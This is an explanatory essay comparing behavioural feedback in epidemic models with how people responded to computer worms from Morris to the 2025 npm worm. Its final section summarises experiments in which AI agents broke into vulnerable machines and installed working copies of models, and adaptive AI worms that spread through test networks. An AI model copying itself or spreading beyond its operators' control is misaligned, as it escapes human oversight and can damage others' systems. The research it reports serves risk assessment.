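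Suppose the invented town, where R0 is 2.5, has a stay-at-home order, and its residents have cut transmission by 60%, which brings Rt to 1. One modeller assumes that they are acting out of fear, and another that they are obeying the order. Both models fit the past equally well, and both correctly forecast steady infections while the order lasts. If the town lifts the order, the first modeller expects Rt to stay at 1, and the second expects it to return to 2.5.

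Modellers can avoid having to predict policy by making projections that depend on stated assumptions, such as those about vaccination or restrictions. *Evaluation of the US COVID-19 Scenario Modeling Hub for informing pandemic response* examined nearly 1.8 million such projections. The assumptions stayed close to reality for 22 weeks on average before new variants invalidated them. Projections for scenarios that never happened remain untested.

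### Three behavioural models in nine places

Gozzi, Perra and Vespignani (2025), in *Comparative evaluation of behavioral epidemic models using COVID-19 data*, tested three ways of representing behaviour in the first wave. They used weekly deaths in Bogotá, Chicago, Jakarta, London, Madrid, New York, Rio de Janeiro, Santiago de Chile and the South African province of Gauteng. The underlying disease model was the same each time, but transmission changed in different ways:

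- The mobility model used Google's records of people's movements. If movement fell by 30%, it cut contacts to 0.7², or 49% of normal.
- The two-group model moved susceptible people into a cautious group as reported deaths rose, and let them drift back later.
- The formula model divided transmission by a number that grew with both recent and total deaths, much like the feedback equations described earlier.

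In the fitting test, the two-group model had the smallest average error in seven of the nine places. On a second score, which penalises models for having more adjustable numbers, it did best in four places and the mobility model did best in five. The researchers did not count the Google data as adjustable numbers, which helped the mobility model on this second score.

For the forecasting test, the researchers fitted each model to the data up to a given week, predicted deaths for the next four weeks, then moved forward a week and repeated the process. Forecasts scored better if they gave narrow ranges that contained the actual number of deaths. The researchers compared each model's score with that of a baseline forecast that deaths would stay at their latest level.

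| Model | Median error score (baseline = 1) | Forecasts that beat the baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Two-group | 0.64 | Nearly 70% |
| Mobility | 0.67 | 60% |
| Formula | 0.83 | 58% |

The two-group model used no data on behaviour but did slightly better than the mobility model. One reason may be that forecasters don't know how much people will move next month, so the mobility model assumed that movement would stay at the latest week's level. The other two models could predict a change. Movement was also a poor guide to infection in some places. Early in 2020, people in Bogotá and Gauteng moved less because of the worldwide emergency, so the mobility model estimated that Rt was below 1 in March or April, although cases and deaths later rose.

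These results suggest that feedback does more than help a model fit the data. However, all three models include behaviour, so the main comparison cannot show how much worse the same disease model would do without it. The researchers also used corrected death counts, which forecasters in 2020 did not have.

Models that fit similarly well sometimes gave very different estimates of R0. In London the estimates ranged only from 2.38 to 2.77, but in Santiago the mobility model gave 4.20, the two-group model 1.87 and the formula model 1.77. Stopping an epidemic requires cutting transmission by 1 − 1/R0, which in Santiago would have meant a 76% cut under the first estimate but less than 50% under the other two. None of the models separates voluntary caution from compliance with orders, so their forecasting scores are little help in predicting the effect of lifting an order.

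### Forecasts up to 20 weeks ahead

Rahmandad, Xu and Ghaffarzadegan (2022), in *Enhancing long-term forecasting*, looked for features associated with accuracy in 61 models whose forecasts of American deaths the CDC had collected. They analysed 490,210 forecasts, made between April 2020 and March 2021, that looked one to 20 weeks ahead. Forecasts became about 8% less accurate with each additional week ahead.

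Models that extended trends in the data predicted well over a few weeks. Beyond four or five weeks, models that represented infection passing between people were more accurate. The group of models that did best on average, at both short and long range, represented transmission and also reset the current number of infections to match the latest data before each forecast. These are correlations, and teams that reset their models may have been more skilled in other ways.

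Behaviour was harder to assess because the models had no standard way of including it. Rahmandad and colleagues read the documentation of the more accurate models and noticed that several made assumptions about how people or governments would respond. One, from the Institute for Health Metrics and Evaluation, assumed restrictions would begin when projected deaths passed eight per million people a day.

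To test the idea, they built a simple model of their own, SEIRb, in which transmission is:

β₀ × w ÷ (1 + af)^k

Here β₀ is transmission when nobody reacts, w is the effect of the weather, and f is the death rate that people perceive, which lags behind the true rate. The numbers a and k set the strength and shape of the response. Perceived risk can rise faster than it falls, so people can stay cautious after the danger has passed.

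The researchers made forecasts for 53 states and territories from 46 starting dates, using only the data available up to each date. SEIRb was the second most accurate model for forecasts more than five weeks ahead. Without the behavioural response, it did worse than most models in the CDC collection.

That is strong evidence that transmission has to change within the model, but weaker evidence for this particular explanation for the change. Without the response, transmission could vary only with the weather, so the model had little chance of following an epidemic that came in waves. The forecast that deaths would stay at their latest level was harder to beat, and it did better than many of the CDC models. Rahmandad and colleagues think this forecast worked because behavioural feedback tends to bring Rt back to 1, where deaths stay roughly constant. SEIRb still beat it up to 20 weeks ahead,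 but the best models' advantage over the constant-deaths forecast stopped growing after 12 weeks.

Leaving out people's response to an epidemic may also explain why models often overestimate its spread. *Predictive performance of international COVID-19 mortality forecasting models* reports that many transmission-based models substantially overestimated it, even within four weeks, probably because people and governments reacted as the situation worsened.

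SEIRb's designers had the benefit of hindsight. The thousands of forecasts are also not fully independent, because the states shared the same large waves. A model that got the autumn 2020 peak right by luck would score well in many states. The test ended before vaccination and the Delta variant had changed the course of deaths, and a response estimated in one period may not hold in the next. *Essays on Behavioral Epidemic Modeling* finds that people's sensitivity to the state of an epidemic varies with total deaths, vaccination and signs of fatigue.

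### Estimating the response from deaths and cases

In *The paradox of neglecting changes in behavior*, Pant, Lalovic and colleagues (2026) fitted four models to deaths in 19 American states and Washington, DC, from March to July 2020. One model kept transmission constant, and in the other three, transmission fell as deaths rose. Each of these three behavioural models fitted better than the constant model in at least 18 of the 20 places. In New York, however, the constant model fitted slightly better than the behavioural model featured in the paper.

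The constant-behaviour model also gave a lower R0 than the behavioural model everywhere, typically by about 1.3, but predicted that a slightly larger share of people would be infected in the end, typically by three percentage points. With constant behaviour, one transmission rate has to fit both the fast rise and the later slowdown, so the fitted rate is moderate. A behavioural model can start with a higher rate and then reduce it.

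This test measured only fit, and a better fit does not mean that caution ended the wave. People in the behavioural models relax as deaths fall, so the models still rely on immunity to explain the decline. The researchers also let the share of infections that were fatal range from about 0.001% to 9%, so the same deaths could come from a large, mild epidemic or a small, deadly one. Antibody surveys could help rule out one of these, but the researchers fitted the models to deaths alone.

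An Italian study illustrates a different problem. Bondesan, Vecchio and colleagues (2026), in *Collective impact of opinion formation on agent-based epidemic dynamics*, estimated how strongly Italians reacted to the number of known active infections in spring 2020. In their model, transmission is proportional to:

(1 − I)^(2r)

Here I is the infected share of the population, and r measures how strongly people react. They estimated r at about 423, so transmission halves when only 0.08% of Italians, or about 50,000 people, are infected. They conclude that behaviour was highly sensitive to case numbers.

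But the researchers fixed the basic transmission rate using the two weeks before the national lockdown, then estimated the reaction to infections from the weeks after it began, so any reduction in transmission caused by the lockdown counts as part of that reaction. The curve closely matches the estimated reactions (R² about 0.97), but those estimates come from the same infection data, and the researchers did not test the curve on a later period.

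The response also looks suspiciously large next to the Japanese evidence. The Italian curve implies that, at the point where transmission halves, a 1% rise in infections cuts transmission by about 0.7%, whereas Watanabe and Yabu found that the same rise cut outings by 0.026%. The two figures measure different things, and the Japanese one excludes responses to national news, but the lockdown probably accounts for much of the difference.

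### One falling curve, several explanations

Suppose Rt in the invented town falls from 2.5 to 1.25 over two months. Residents may have become careful or immune, or the weather may have made the disease harder to pass on. Immunity lowers Rt faster when the most sociable people catch the disease first. To see how much faster, suppose a tenth of residents have 37 contacts a day and the rest have seven, which keeps the average at ten. Suppose also that people's chances of catching and spreading the disease are proportional to their contacts.

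| Explanation | What would halve Rt | Evidence that would help to identify it |
|---|---|---|
| Caution | Residents cut their contacts from ten a day to five | Contact diaries |
| Immunity, if everyone is equally sociable | 50% of residents have been infected | Antibody tests |
| Immunity, if contacts vary | 21% have been infected, including 61% of the most sociable tenth | Antibody tests combined with questions about contacts |
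| Season | Each contact becomes half as likely to pass on the disease | Comparisons with other years and climates |

Several causes can also combine. If caution, immunity and the season each cut transmission by 20%, Rt falls to about 1.28, which would be hard to distinguish from 1.25 in real data. Rahmandad and colleagues cite research that found warmer days had only a modest effect on COVID-19 transmission, so the season alone is unlikely to halve Rt.

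The explanation matters for what happens next, because only immunity would keep Rt at 1.25 once people relaxed and the weather changed.

No single kind of data settles the matter. Contact diaries record how many people someone met, but not necessarily why they met so few. Surveys can record reasons, as the British survey did by separating cancelled restaurant visits from those that people chose to skip. Surveys that cover only attitudes are less useful. In the Italian regions that Proverbio and colleagues studied, the correlation between mask wearing and hearing about COVID-19 from various sources ranged from zero to about 0.6. Antibody tests measure past infection directly, but antibodies can fade, and the tests alone do not show whether the most sociable people were infected first.

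The timing of a lockdown order does not always help with prediction either. When Israel imposed its first lockdown, analysts expected a sharp bend in the number of hospital patients but did not see one. *Coupling between risk and cautious behavior affect epidemic morbidity, mortality and dynamics* (Sanders, 2025) suggests that news from Italy and China had already made vulnerable people careful. A simulation shows that such caution could smooth the curve, but Sanders does not test this explanation against data on what people did.

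More infection data may not solve the problem in time to be useful. *Data-informed parameter estimation in behavioral epidemic models* used simulated epidemics and found that estimates of the behavioural response were biased in the early stages, when governments most need them.

### How often modellers included behaviour and tested it

Before COVID-19, modellers rarely checked behavioural assumptions against data. Weston, Hauck and Amlôt (2018), in *Infection prevention behaviour and infectious disease modelling*, found that just under half of papers used behavioural data, well above the 15% that Verelst and colleagues reported. But Weston's team reviewed only 42 papers, chosen because individuals in the models made their own decisions about protection.

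During the pandemic, data became plentiful, but many models still left behaviour out, including about half of those in the Belgian review by Bagaforo and colleagues. Whether a model included it depended on the model's purpose. Behaviour appeared in 33 of the 39 models that assessed restrictions and similar measures, but much less often in short-term forecasts. Only 15 of 67 models in a European forecasting project explicitly included it. Leaving it out may do little harm over a week or two, when habits change slowly, but Rahmandad and colleagues' results suggest that it does more harm over longer periods.

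Of the 48 Belgian models that included behaviour, 32 used contact surveys, mobility data or both. The other 16 mostly assumed that behaviour changed on the dates when policies did. None of the models used surveys of perceived risk, and the reviewers found no feedback or game-theoretic models. Modellers therefore used the data mainly as inputs describing how people had behaved. To test a feedback model, they would have had to withhold those data, use the model to predict people's contacts from the course of the epidemic, and compare the predictions with the contact surveys.

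## Patching, disconnecting and refusing to run software

How people protect computers is easier to record than how they protect themselves. A researcher can test remotely every day whether the owner of a machine has repaired it, without relying on what anyone remembers or admits. Such records for several computer worms show that worms prompt people to protect their machines, but often only after most infections have happened.

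### Three responses and their counterparts in disease

A patch is a software change that removes a weakness an attacker could use. It gives a machine something like immunity to one strain of a disease, protecting it against any worm that relies on that weakness but no others. Disconnecting a machine from the network, like cutting contacts, keeps out everything that would arrive that way, but only until someone reconnects it. Refusing to run a program, such as an email attachment, is like avoiding a single exposure, and it helps only against replicators that need someone to run them.

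Like vaccination, patching outlasts the fear that prompted it, because nobody removes a patch when a worm becomes rare.

The comparison with disease fails in several ways. A machine feels no fear, so its owner has to respond, and the owner may not know that it is infected. One administrator may look after thousands of machines and protect or expose them all with one decision. Updates can install automatically on the computers of people who have never heard of the worm. Recovery also doesn't bring immunity. Restarting a computer removed Code Red, a worm of 2001, but the machine could be reinfected immediately unless its owner had also patched it.

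### Disconnecting from the network

The Internet consisted of about 60,000 computers, many of them at universities, when the Morris worm appeared on the evening of 2 November 1988. The worm destroyed no files, but copies piled up on the same machines and slowed them until some could do nothing but run the worm, so administrators noticed within hours.

Eichin and Rochlis (1989), in *With Microscope and Tweezers*, compare the defences people tried against the worm. Cutting a site off from the network completely was often inconvenient, but it was simple and very effective. Many sites instead turned off only their email, because they had learned that the worm was using it. This did little good, since the worm had other ways in, and it also blocked messages explaining how to stop the worm.

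Those messages travelled slowly. Andy Sudduth of Harvard posted a warning, with three steps for stopping the worm, at 3:34 the next morning. A computer that should have passed it on was off the network for most of the crisis. According to the time stamps that Eichin and Rochlis reproduce, the warning took more than two days to reach Project Athena, a computing project at MIT. Spafford (1991) records in *The Internet Worm Incident* that a message he sent from Purdue University at 8:18 that morning took nearly 13 hours to reach the University of Maryland. Improved patches went out that evening, but many sites did not receive them until the following day.

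The worm also contributed to these delays by overloading machines that carried mail. But in Computerwoche's *Morris worm turns 20*, Eric Allman, who wrote the mail program that the worm exploited, blames disconnection for the slow recovery. A person who stays at home during an epidemic can still hear the news and receive medicine, but a site that left the network in 1988 lost its main source of warnings and repairs. Some people still got through by telephone.

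Disconnecting also affected many machines that were not infected. The research institute SRI shut down more than 120 computers and then found the worm on a third to a half of them. Students at MIT's computer science laboratory switched off network equipment, but people whose machines the worm could not infect complained, so the students turned it back on and unplugged only the vulnerable machines. *The Morris Worm* reports that some institutions stayed off the network for up to a week.

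Most administrators acted because their own machines had slowed down or a colleague had warned them. Fewer acted on orders, though the Defense Communications Agency closed the mail links between the military network and the research network for about a day. By about 9 p.m. on 3 November, 28 hours after the worm appeared, staff at Purdue had published a simple way to block it. Nobody measured how many infections these measures prevented.

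By 2017, when the NotPetya worm struck, a company could disconnect its offices worldwide with a single order. NotPetya destroyed data on the machines it reached. Halstead and Righetti (2026), in *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms*, estimate that it did about $10 billion of damage, although it was meant to harm only Ukraine. The shipping company Maersk took about two hours to disconnect its whole network, and by then the worm had ruined much of it. Maersk could restore its central directory of users and machines only because a power cut had taken a copy in its Ghana office offline before the worm got there.

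Disconnection causes harm of its own, as avoidance of disease does. When the WannaCry worm reached English hospitals, six weeks before NotPetya, some uninfected hospitals turned off email and other systems as a precaution, which disrupted patient care.

### Patching after Code Red

The Code Red worm infected computers running a Microsoft web server. Microsoft had published a patch on 26 June 2001, 23 days before the main outbreak. *Code-Red* (Moore, Shannon and claffy, 2002) reports that the worm reached more than 359,000 machines in under 14 hours on 19 July. Moore and colleagues detected infected machines by their attempts to contact unused addresses. The worm stopped spreading at midnight UTC, as its author had programmed it to do, and started again on 1 August.

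During the 12-day pause, owners had a free patch, heavy news coverage and a known date for the worm's return. From 24 July, the researchers tested 10,000 machines a day, chosen at random from those infected on 19 July. Until the end of the month, the number of patched machines rose by an average of only 1.5% a day. After the worm began to spread again, the patched share rose from 32% to 64%.

People therefore seem to have responded more to a worm that was actually spreading than to a forecast that it would spread. The evidence is imperfect, because Code Red II, an unrelated and more dangerous worm that used the same weakness, appeared on 4 August and gave owners another reason to act. The rise in patching also took time, and on 14 August the patched share in the ten countries with the most infections still averaged only about 48%, weighted by July infections. Many machines did not answer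 the researchers' tests, perhaps because their owners had switched off the web server or an Internet provider was blocking the traffic.

Some of the delay arose because the problem was hard to notice. The number of infected machines rose at about eight each morning, local time, and fell in the afternoon and evening. Companies do not usually switch off their web servers at night, so Moore and colleagues suspect that many of these machines were office computers whose users did not know they were running a web server. Code Red did little obvious harm to most machines, and such users would have had no reason to think that news about a flaw in web servers applied to them.

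By 14 August, owners had patched 66% of the affected machines in Britain and 60% in the United States, but only 20% in South Korea and 13% in China. The researchers blame poor communication with countries where people do not speak English. That can't be the whole explanation, because Germany (56%) and the Netherlands (46%) did better than Australia (37%). Professional maintenance may matter as much as language. Owners had patched 81% of machines with .edu addresses, which are mostly at American universities, compared with 56% of those with .com addresses.

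A few Internet providers quickly notified customers whose machines were spreading the worm, or temporarily blocked web traffic to and from their customers, so some owners did not have to act. In a disease epidemic, such a block would be closer to an isolation order than to avoidance.

### A flaw announced six weeks before its worm

The owners in the Code Red survey had all been infected already, so their behaviour does not show how people respond to a warning alone. *Security holes... Who cares?* (Rescorla, 2003) measured the response to a warning and then to a worm. On 30 July 2002 the developers of OpenSSL, software that encrypts web traffic, announced a flaw that let an attacker take over a server, and published patches the same day. Slapper, a worm that used the flaw, appeared on 13 September. Rescorla tested 891 servers repeatedly during this period.

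After a week, administrators had fixed 23% of the servers, and after two weeks just under a third. Then they almost stopped, and nearly 60% of the servers were still vulnerable when Slapper arrived. Its arrival set off another round of repairs, but the curve Rescorla fitted to the data levels off with about a third of the servers never fixed. He infers that about a third of administrators act on an announcement, about a third wait for an attack, and about a third do nothing.

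The people who waited had probably not missed the first announcement, because news of the worm came through the same channels. Rescorla thinks many had decided, consciously or not, to put up with a theoretical danger and act on a real one. Waiting can be sensible, since a patch takes time to install and sometimes breaks things. Geoffard and Philipson's decision rule, under which people take precautions once the risk passes a threshold, describes these administrators quite well.

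The administrators' behaviour fits the feedback models less well. If they were responding to prevalence, patching should have sped up as Slapper infected more servers, but both rounds of repairs were fastest at the start and faded within about three weeks. Administrators seem to have reacted to the news that a worm existed rather than to how common it was. Rescorla could not test this directly because he did not count Slapper's infections.

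People also did little beyond what their suppliers told them to do. Administrators could have removed the danger by switching off an outdated encryption option, which only required changing a setting and restarting the server. They appeared to have done this on no more than ten of the 891 servers, probably because most suppliers' announcements didn't mention it. OpenSSL's developers released a better version of the repair ten days after the first, but most people who had installed the first version didn't install the new one. Rescorla concludes that users have "a limited appetite for security fixes".

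Large operators were much more careful than small ones. Rescorla grouped the servers by network address block, as a rough guide to who ran them.

| Servers in the sample with the same operator | Still vulnerable after 27 days |
|---|---|
| 1–4 | 71% |
| 5–15 | 50% |
| 15–30 | 33% |
| 30–100 (a single company) | 15% |

Two sudden falls in the number of vulnerable servers happened when two of these hosting companies each fixed their machines in bulk. Another company fixed none of its machines after the announcement, then fixed them all after Slapper appeared. An epidemic model can usually average over thousands of separate decisions, but here a few people's decisions visibly changed the total.

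WannaCry followed the same sequence on a larger scale. Microsoft published a patch in March 2017, and the worm appeared in May. Halstead and Righetti estimate that it did about $1 billion of damage. An accidental "kill switch" in its code halted it after seven hours, so its end is not evidence that patching or fear can stop a worm. NotPetya used the same weakness in June, after weeks of worldwide news about WannaCry, and still infected unpatched machines. But it could also spread to patched machines inside a company by other means, so its success does not show that people had learned nothing from WannaCry.

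### A model with patching and congestion

On 19 July 2001, Code Red's attempts to reach new machines fell between 20:00 UTC and midnight, before the worm was programmed to stop. Simple growth models could not explain this decline. In *Code Red Worm Propagation Modeling and Analysis*, Zou, Gong and Towsley (2002) therefore added two effects to the SIR model: owners patch machines that the worm has not yet reached, and the worm's own traffic clogs the network, which slows the worm's spread.

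In this two-factor model, S is the number of vulnerable machines, I the number spreading the worm, R the number that owners have cleaned and protected after infection, and Q the number that owners have protected before infection. J is the number ever infected, I + R, and N is the total. The equations are:

dS/dt = −βSI − dQ/dt

dR/dt = γI

dQ/dt = μSJ

β = β₀(1 − I/N)^η

The first equation subtracts both new infections and newly patched machines from the vulnerable group. (The usual division by N is included in β.) The second works as in the SIR model. The third represents behavioural feedback. Each owner patches at a rate μJ, which is proportional to the number of machines ever infected. That number cannot fall, so owners never become less likely to patch, much like the people in Weitz and colleagues' model who respond to total deaths. The fourth equation represents congestion, which makes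 each infected machine spread the worm more slowly as the number of infected machines grows, and η sets the strength of this effect.

Zou and colleagues modelled a million machines with β₀ = 0.8/N, γ = 0.05, μ = 0.06/N and η = 3, which gives an R0 of 16 (0.8 ÷ 0.05). Early in the outbreak, the worm infects about 13 machines for every one that an owner protects in time (0.8 ÷ 0.06), so patching hardly slows it. Congestion matters more later. If half the machines were spreading the worm, each would infect others at an eighth of the original rate ((1 − 0.5)³ = 1/8).

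The model matches the fall in the evening. It also implies that only about 60% of the vulnerable machines online had been infected with the worm by 19:00 UTC, compared with nearly all in an earlier analysis.

The match is weak evidence for the two factors, because the researchers chose the numbers in the equations to produce it. They also did not consider a simpler explanation, that people were switching off infected office computers and going home. The hours from 20:00 UTC to midnight are 4 p.m. to 8 p.m. on the east coast of the United States, the country with 44% of the infected machines, and Moore and colleagues found that people did this at that time of day in August.

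The two teams also interpret the same data differently. Zou and colleagues say that more than 150,000 machines had stopped spreading the worm before midnight and treat this as a sign of patching and filtering. Moore and colleagues, who collected the data, report that only "a few" had stopped during the day. They say most stopped in the last hour, and attribute the large rise in stopped machines to the worm's programmed stop.

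### Doubling time and response delay

The worm's speed matters more than the exact strength of the response. While targets are plentiful, infections grow during the response delay by a factor of:

2^(response delay ÷ doubling time)

In the invented town, infections at first double every 2.3 days, so they grow eightfold if people take a week to react. Code Red doubled every 37 minutes, so a delay of two hours would have allowed slightly more growth.

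Slammer, a worm that infected Microsoft database software in January 2003, spread about 260 times as fast as Code Red. The number of infected machines doubled every 8.5 seconds at first, according to *The Spread of the Sapphire/Slammer Worm* (Moore, Paxson and colleagues, 2003).

| Replicator | Doubling time | Growth during a one-hour delay | Time to grow a thousandfold |
|---|---|---|---|
| The disease in the invented town | 2.3 days | 1.3% | 23 days |
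| Code Red | 37 minutes | Threefold | 6 hours |
| Slammer | 8.5 seconds | Runs out of targets | 85 seconds |

A worm that has infected 1% of the vulnerable machines needs about seven more doublings to infect nearly all of them. At their early growth rates, this would take Code Red a little over four hours and Slammer about a minute. The real times are longer because growth slows as targets run out, but an administrator who heard of Slammer when it had reached 1% of its targets would still have had no time to act.

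*Inside the Slammer Worm* (Moore, Paxson, Savage and colleagues, 2003) reports that the worm infected at least 75,000 machines and reached more than 90% of vulnerable ones within ten minutes. It began spreading just before 05:30 UTC (00:30 in New York) on a Saturday. eWeek notes that the patch was six months old, but that thousands of systems still lacked it, including some at Microsoft.

People reacted quickly by human standards, and within an hour many sites were blocking Slammer's traffic. This eased the congestion that had contributed to cancelled flights and failed cash machines, but it came too late to limit the worm's spread, because Slammer had already infected almost every machine it could. The blocks also caused unusually little disruption, because few important services used the same kind of traffic. If Slammer had spread through ordinary web traffic, blocking it might have done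 more harm than the worm.

Congestion did act in time, slowing Slammer's growth about three minutes after the worm started, when infected machines were competing for the same network capacity. Zou and colleagues had included this effect in a model published two months earlier. Congestion was poor protection, though, because it caused much of the damage itself.

Software can react faster than people. *Modeling and Automated Containment of Worms* (Sellke, Shroff and Bagchi, 2005) describes an automatic method for stopping a worm in its early stages. A simple limit on contacts shows how this could work. Code Red and Slammer tried random addresses out of about 4.3 billion. Code Red could infect 360,000 machines, so it needed about 12,000 attempts, on average, to find one. If every network automatically cut off any machine that had tried 10,000 new addresses, each infected machine would infect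 fewer than one other on average, and the worm would die out. Code Red, at 11 attempts a second, would reach the limit in 15 minutes. Slammer, at about 4,000 a second, would reach it in 2.5 seconds. The limit would have to be in place beforehand, and it would not stop a worm that already had a list of vulnerable addresses.

### Refusing to run a program

Some replicators cannot spread until a person runs them, which gives people a chance to refuse. Melissa in 1999 and ILOVEYOU in 2000 arrived as email attachments, and when someone opened one, it sent itself to people in that person's address book. Melissa sent up to 50 copies. If all 50 went to vulnerable computers and one in five recipients opened the attachment, each infection would cause ten more. For each infection to cause fewer than one more, fewer than one recipient in 50 would have to open it.

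Refusal on that scale is hard to achieve, particularly when the message comes from someone the recipient knows. People usually learn from friends and colleagues which dangers to avoid, but here the friend's name made the attachment seem safe. The virus did spread more slowly because it needed a click, so each copy had to wait for someone to read their email. Administrators could use that time to filter the messages for everyone. Some organisations, including the British parliament, could not rely on refusal, so they disconnected, temporarily shutting down email to keep ILOVEYOU out.

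Most software now installs other software without anyone's approval. The npm registry, for example, is a public collection of JavaScript packages, which are pieces of code that developers build into their programs. Developers' computers often download these packages automatically. In September 2025 a worm called Shai-Hulud spread through the registry by taking over developers' accounts and publishing infected versions of their packages. It affected several hundred packages before the registry's staff removed them, and a larger wave followed in November.

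After that autumn's attacks on npm, several programs that install packages offered a waiting period, a setting that makes them ignore any version younger than a chosen age. Suppose a developer chooses three days, and someone discovers an infected version 12 hours after its release. The registry removes it, so the developer's computer never runs it, even if the developer isn't afraid of the worm or paying attention while it spreads. If 80% of installations had the same setting, the infected version would reach only a fifth as many machines before someone discovered it.

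A waiting period works only if someone else finds the problem before the period ends. Security companies scan new packages automatically, but some attacks are found by people who did not wait and noticed something odd. If everyone waited and nobody scanned, the infected version would go undiscovered for three days and then spread as before. Avoiding disease usually makes other people safer, but if many people wait to install new software, everyone could get less warning.

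Waiting also delays patches, because they arrive as new versions too. A developer who refuses all new versions for three days is safer from infected packages but stays exposed for three more days to any flaw they fix. Some of the tools therefore let users make exceptions. The administrators in Rescorla's study faced much the same choice, and those who delayed had at least one good reason, since a new version can be worse than the old one.

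### When the feedback works

None of these studies measured a prevalence elasticity, because they record when people acted but not how many infections people knew about at the time. The timing gives some idea of what people were reacting to.

| Outbreak | Main response | What seems to have prompted it | When it came |
|---|---|---|---|
| Morris worm, 1988 | Disconnecting, then patching | Infections on people's own machines, and warnings; orders on the military network | The same night and the next day |
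| Code Red, 2001 | Patching | News, weakly; the worm's return, more strongly | Mostly weeks after the first outbreak |
| Slapper, 2002 | Patching | News of the flaw, then news of the worm | In two rounds of about three weeks |
| Slammer, 2003 | Blocking traffic | Congestion | Within an hour, after nearly all the infections |
| NotPetya, 2017 | Disconnecting | Infections, then orders within companies | Within hours, too late for many machines |
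| npm worm, 2025 | Refusing new versions | News of attacks | Mostly after the first wave |

Rescorla's figures give a rough idea of how slowly a worm would have to spread for patching to restrain it. A worm that starts on one machine needs about 20 doublings to reach a million. Nearly all the administrators who acted on the first announcement did so within three weeks. They would finish before the worm reached a million machines only if it doubled no more than about once a day.

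Even then, patching would stop only a weakly contagious worm. With 60% of machines still vulnerable, Rt falls below 1 only if R0 was below about 1.7. If news of the worm reduces the vulnerable share to a third, the limit rises to 3. Code Red far exceeded both limits. If an infected machine spread the worm for a day before its owner dealt with it, R0 would have been about 28, and infections would still have doubled every two hours with two-thirds of the machines patched.

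Feedback during an outbreak therefore works best against a replicator that spreads slowly and causes obvious trouble, on machines that a few attentive operators control. Disconnecting can make up for slow patching because it takes minutes and does not require anyone to understand the flaw. But the delay helps only if repairs can still reach the machines and someone installs them before reconnecting.

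To slow anything faster, people have to act before the outbreak, with automatic updates, limits on traffic or waiting periods. Fear often contributes to these precautions too. Developers adopted waiting periods because of earlier attacks, and the administrators who patched after Slapper appeared were also protecting themselves against the next worm to use the same flaw. In these cases one outbreak changes how people prepare for the next, so a response delay of weeks matters much less.

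## What experiments with self-copying AI show about these responses

The Slammer worm infected nearly every vulnerable machine before anyone could act. Researchers have since built worms that use an AI model to work out how to enter each machine, and these spread far more slowly. In the most complete test, one took about five days to reach half of a 33-machine network. People can respond in that time, but a worm that adapts to its targets is harder to stop with a patch.

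### From separate skills to whole copies

A trained AI model is a large file of numbers, called weights or parameters, and needs other software to run. To copy itself to another computer, a model has to gain access to that computer, move the file across and get the software working there. Companies keep the weights of their strongest models secret, but anyone can download an open-weight model.

In 2025 Black, Cooper Stickland and colleagues tested these skills separately with RepliBench, a set of 86 tasks. The leading models succeeded at many of the tasks, but the researchers concluded that the models did not yet pose a credible threat of self-replication. The British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) reported that models were good at obtaining computing power but struggled to install copies on it and keep their access. That year, researchers at Fudan University in China found that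 11 of 32 AI systems could copy themselves without human help, though the systems did not have to break into another machine first.

In *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*, Air, Volkov and colleagues (2026) at Palisade Research, a non-profit that studies AI risks, tested whether an AI agent could also break into the computer that would host the copy. They put the agent on one computer and gave it the address of a deliberately vulnerable server. Claude Opus 4, which Anthropic released in May 2025, broke in and set up a working copy of a model in 2 of 36 attempts (6%). Claude Opus 4.6, released nine months later, succeeded in 29 of 36 (81%).

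Those percentages leave out attempts in which the model refused the task, as Opus 4.6 did four times. Claude installed Qwen, an open-weight model from Alibaba, rather than itself, because it has no access to its own weights. All the improvement was in the last stage, getting the copied model running. Opus 4 had already broken into the easy target in all 36 attempts but seldom completed that stage.

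Qwen3.6-27B, a smaller member of the same family that runs on a single data-centre processor, copied itself in 33% of attempts. In one demonstration, it spread from a machine in Canada to others in the United States, Finland and India in 2 hours 41 minutes after a single instruction.

Guan, Blanchard and colleagues (2026), in *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms*, built a complete worm around an open-weight model. They released it 15 times, for seven days each, on an isolated network of 33 virtual machines that imitated a company's servers, office computers and connected devices. By the end of a run it had taken control of 23.1 machines on average, or 70%, and copied itself to 20.4, or 62%. (The paper gives the first share as 73.8%, which is 23.1 divided by the 31.3 weaknesses that the worm identified, not by the 33 machines.)

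A full attack succeeded about 37% of the time, according to the newsletter Import AI (2026). But when one copy stopped attacking a machine, another could try. If each attempt had an independent 37% chance of success, at least one of three would succeed about 75% of the time. Real attempts are not fully independent, since some machines are harder to attack than others.

In October, Anthropic published *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter*, in which Zhou and Freeman (2026) asked whether a model could spread through household devices such as television boxes and smart ovens. According to *Anthropic says small AI models could soon copy themselves onto everyday devices* (Nolan, 2026), an open-weight model called GLM-5.2 reached all eight devices on a simulated network in four of five trials. Models small enough to run on household devices could do many of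 the individual steps but could not complete the whole sequence. Zhou and Freeman expect small models to match GLM-5.2 by the end of 2026 if they keep improving at their past rate.

Small models also did better when they left notes for later copies. Unlike a conventional worm, they improved with practice, and their success rate at setting themselves up on a device rose from 45% in the first generation to as much as 84% in later ones.

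### How easy the tests were

Gregory Kurtzer, the founder of the Rocky Linux operating system, dismissed Anthropic's findings. Nolan reports that he objected that the researchers' own software launched the AI programs, that the researchers told the programs to spread, and that the target machines required no password. Zhou and Freeman concede much of this. Saxton (2026) notes in *A language model on the computer that runs my lights* that Zhou and Freeman treat the results as an upper bound because of the missing passwords, and quotes their statement that "We don't yet have a full rogue replicator". The objection about the instruction to spread is weaker if the worry is that somebody will release a worm on purpose, because that person would give the same instruction.

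The other experiments were easy in similar ways. Guan and colleagues planted at least one weakness on every machine, let every machine reach every other, and installed no antivirus or other active defence. A worm in a real company would have to find the vulnerable machines among better-protected ones without setting off an alarm. Air and colleagues used targets with one simple weakness each. They think finding suitable machines would probably be the main obstacle outside the laboratory.

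One reason is that the models are large. The version of Qwen that Claude installed takes up about 119 gigabytes. Sending that much data takes 16 minutes at a gigabit per second, but over 13 hours on a home connection that uploads at 20 megabits per second. The receiving machine also needs one or two powerful graphics processors (GPUs), the chips that run most large AI models, and few servers on the Internet have them.

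Guan's worm partly avoided this problem. Only five of the 33 machines counted as having a GPU, and copies on the others sent their queries to a model running elsewhere. In the main runs, however, the researchers provided the shared pool of processors that ran this model. In a separate test, the worm succeeded in installing the model on a captured machine in 22 of 32 attempts.

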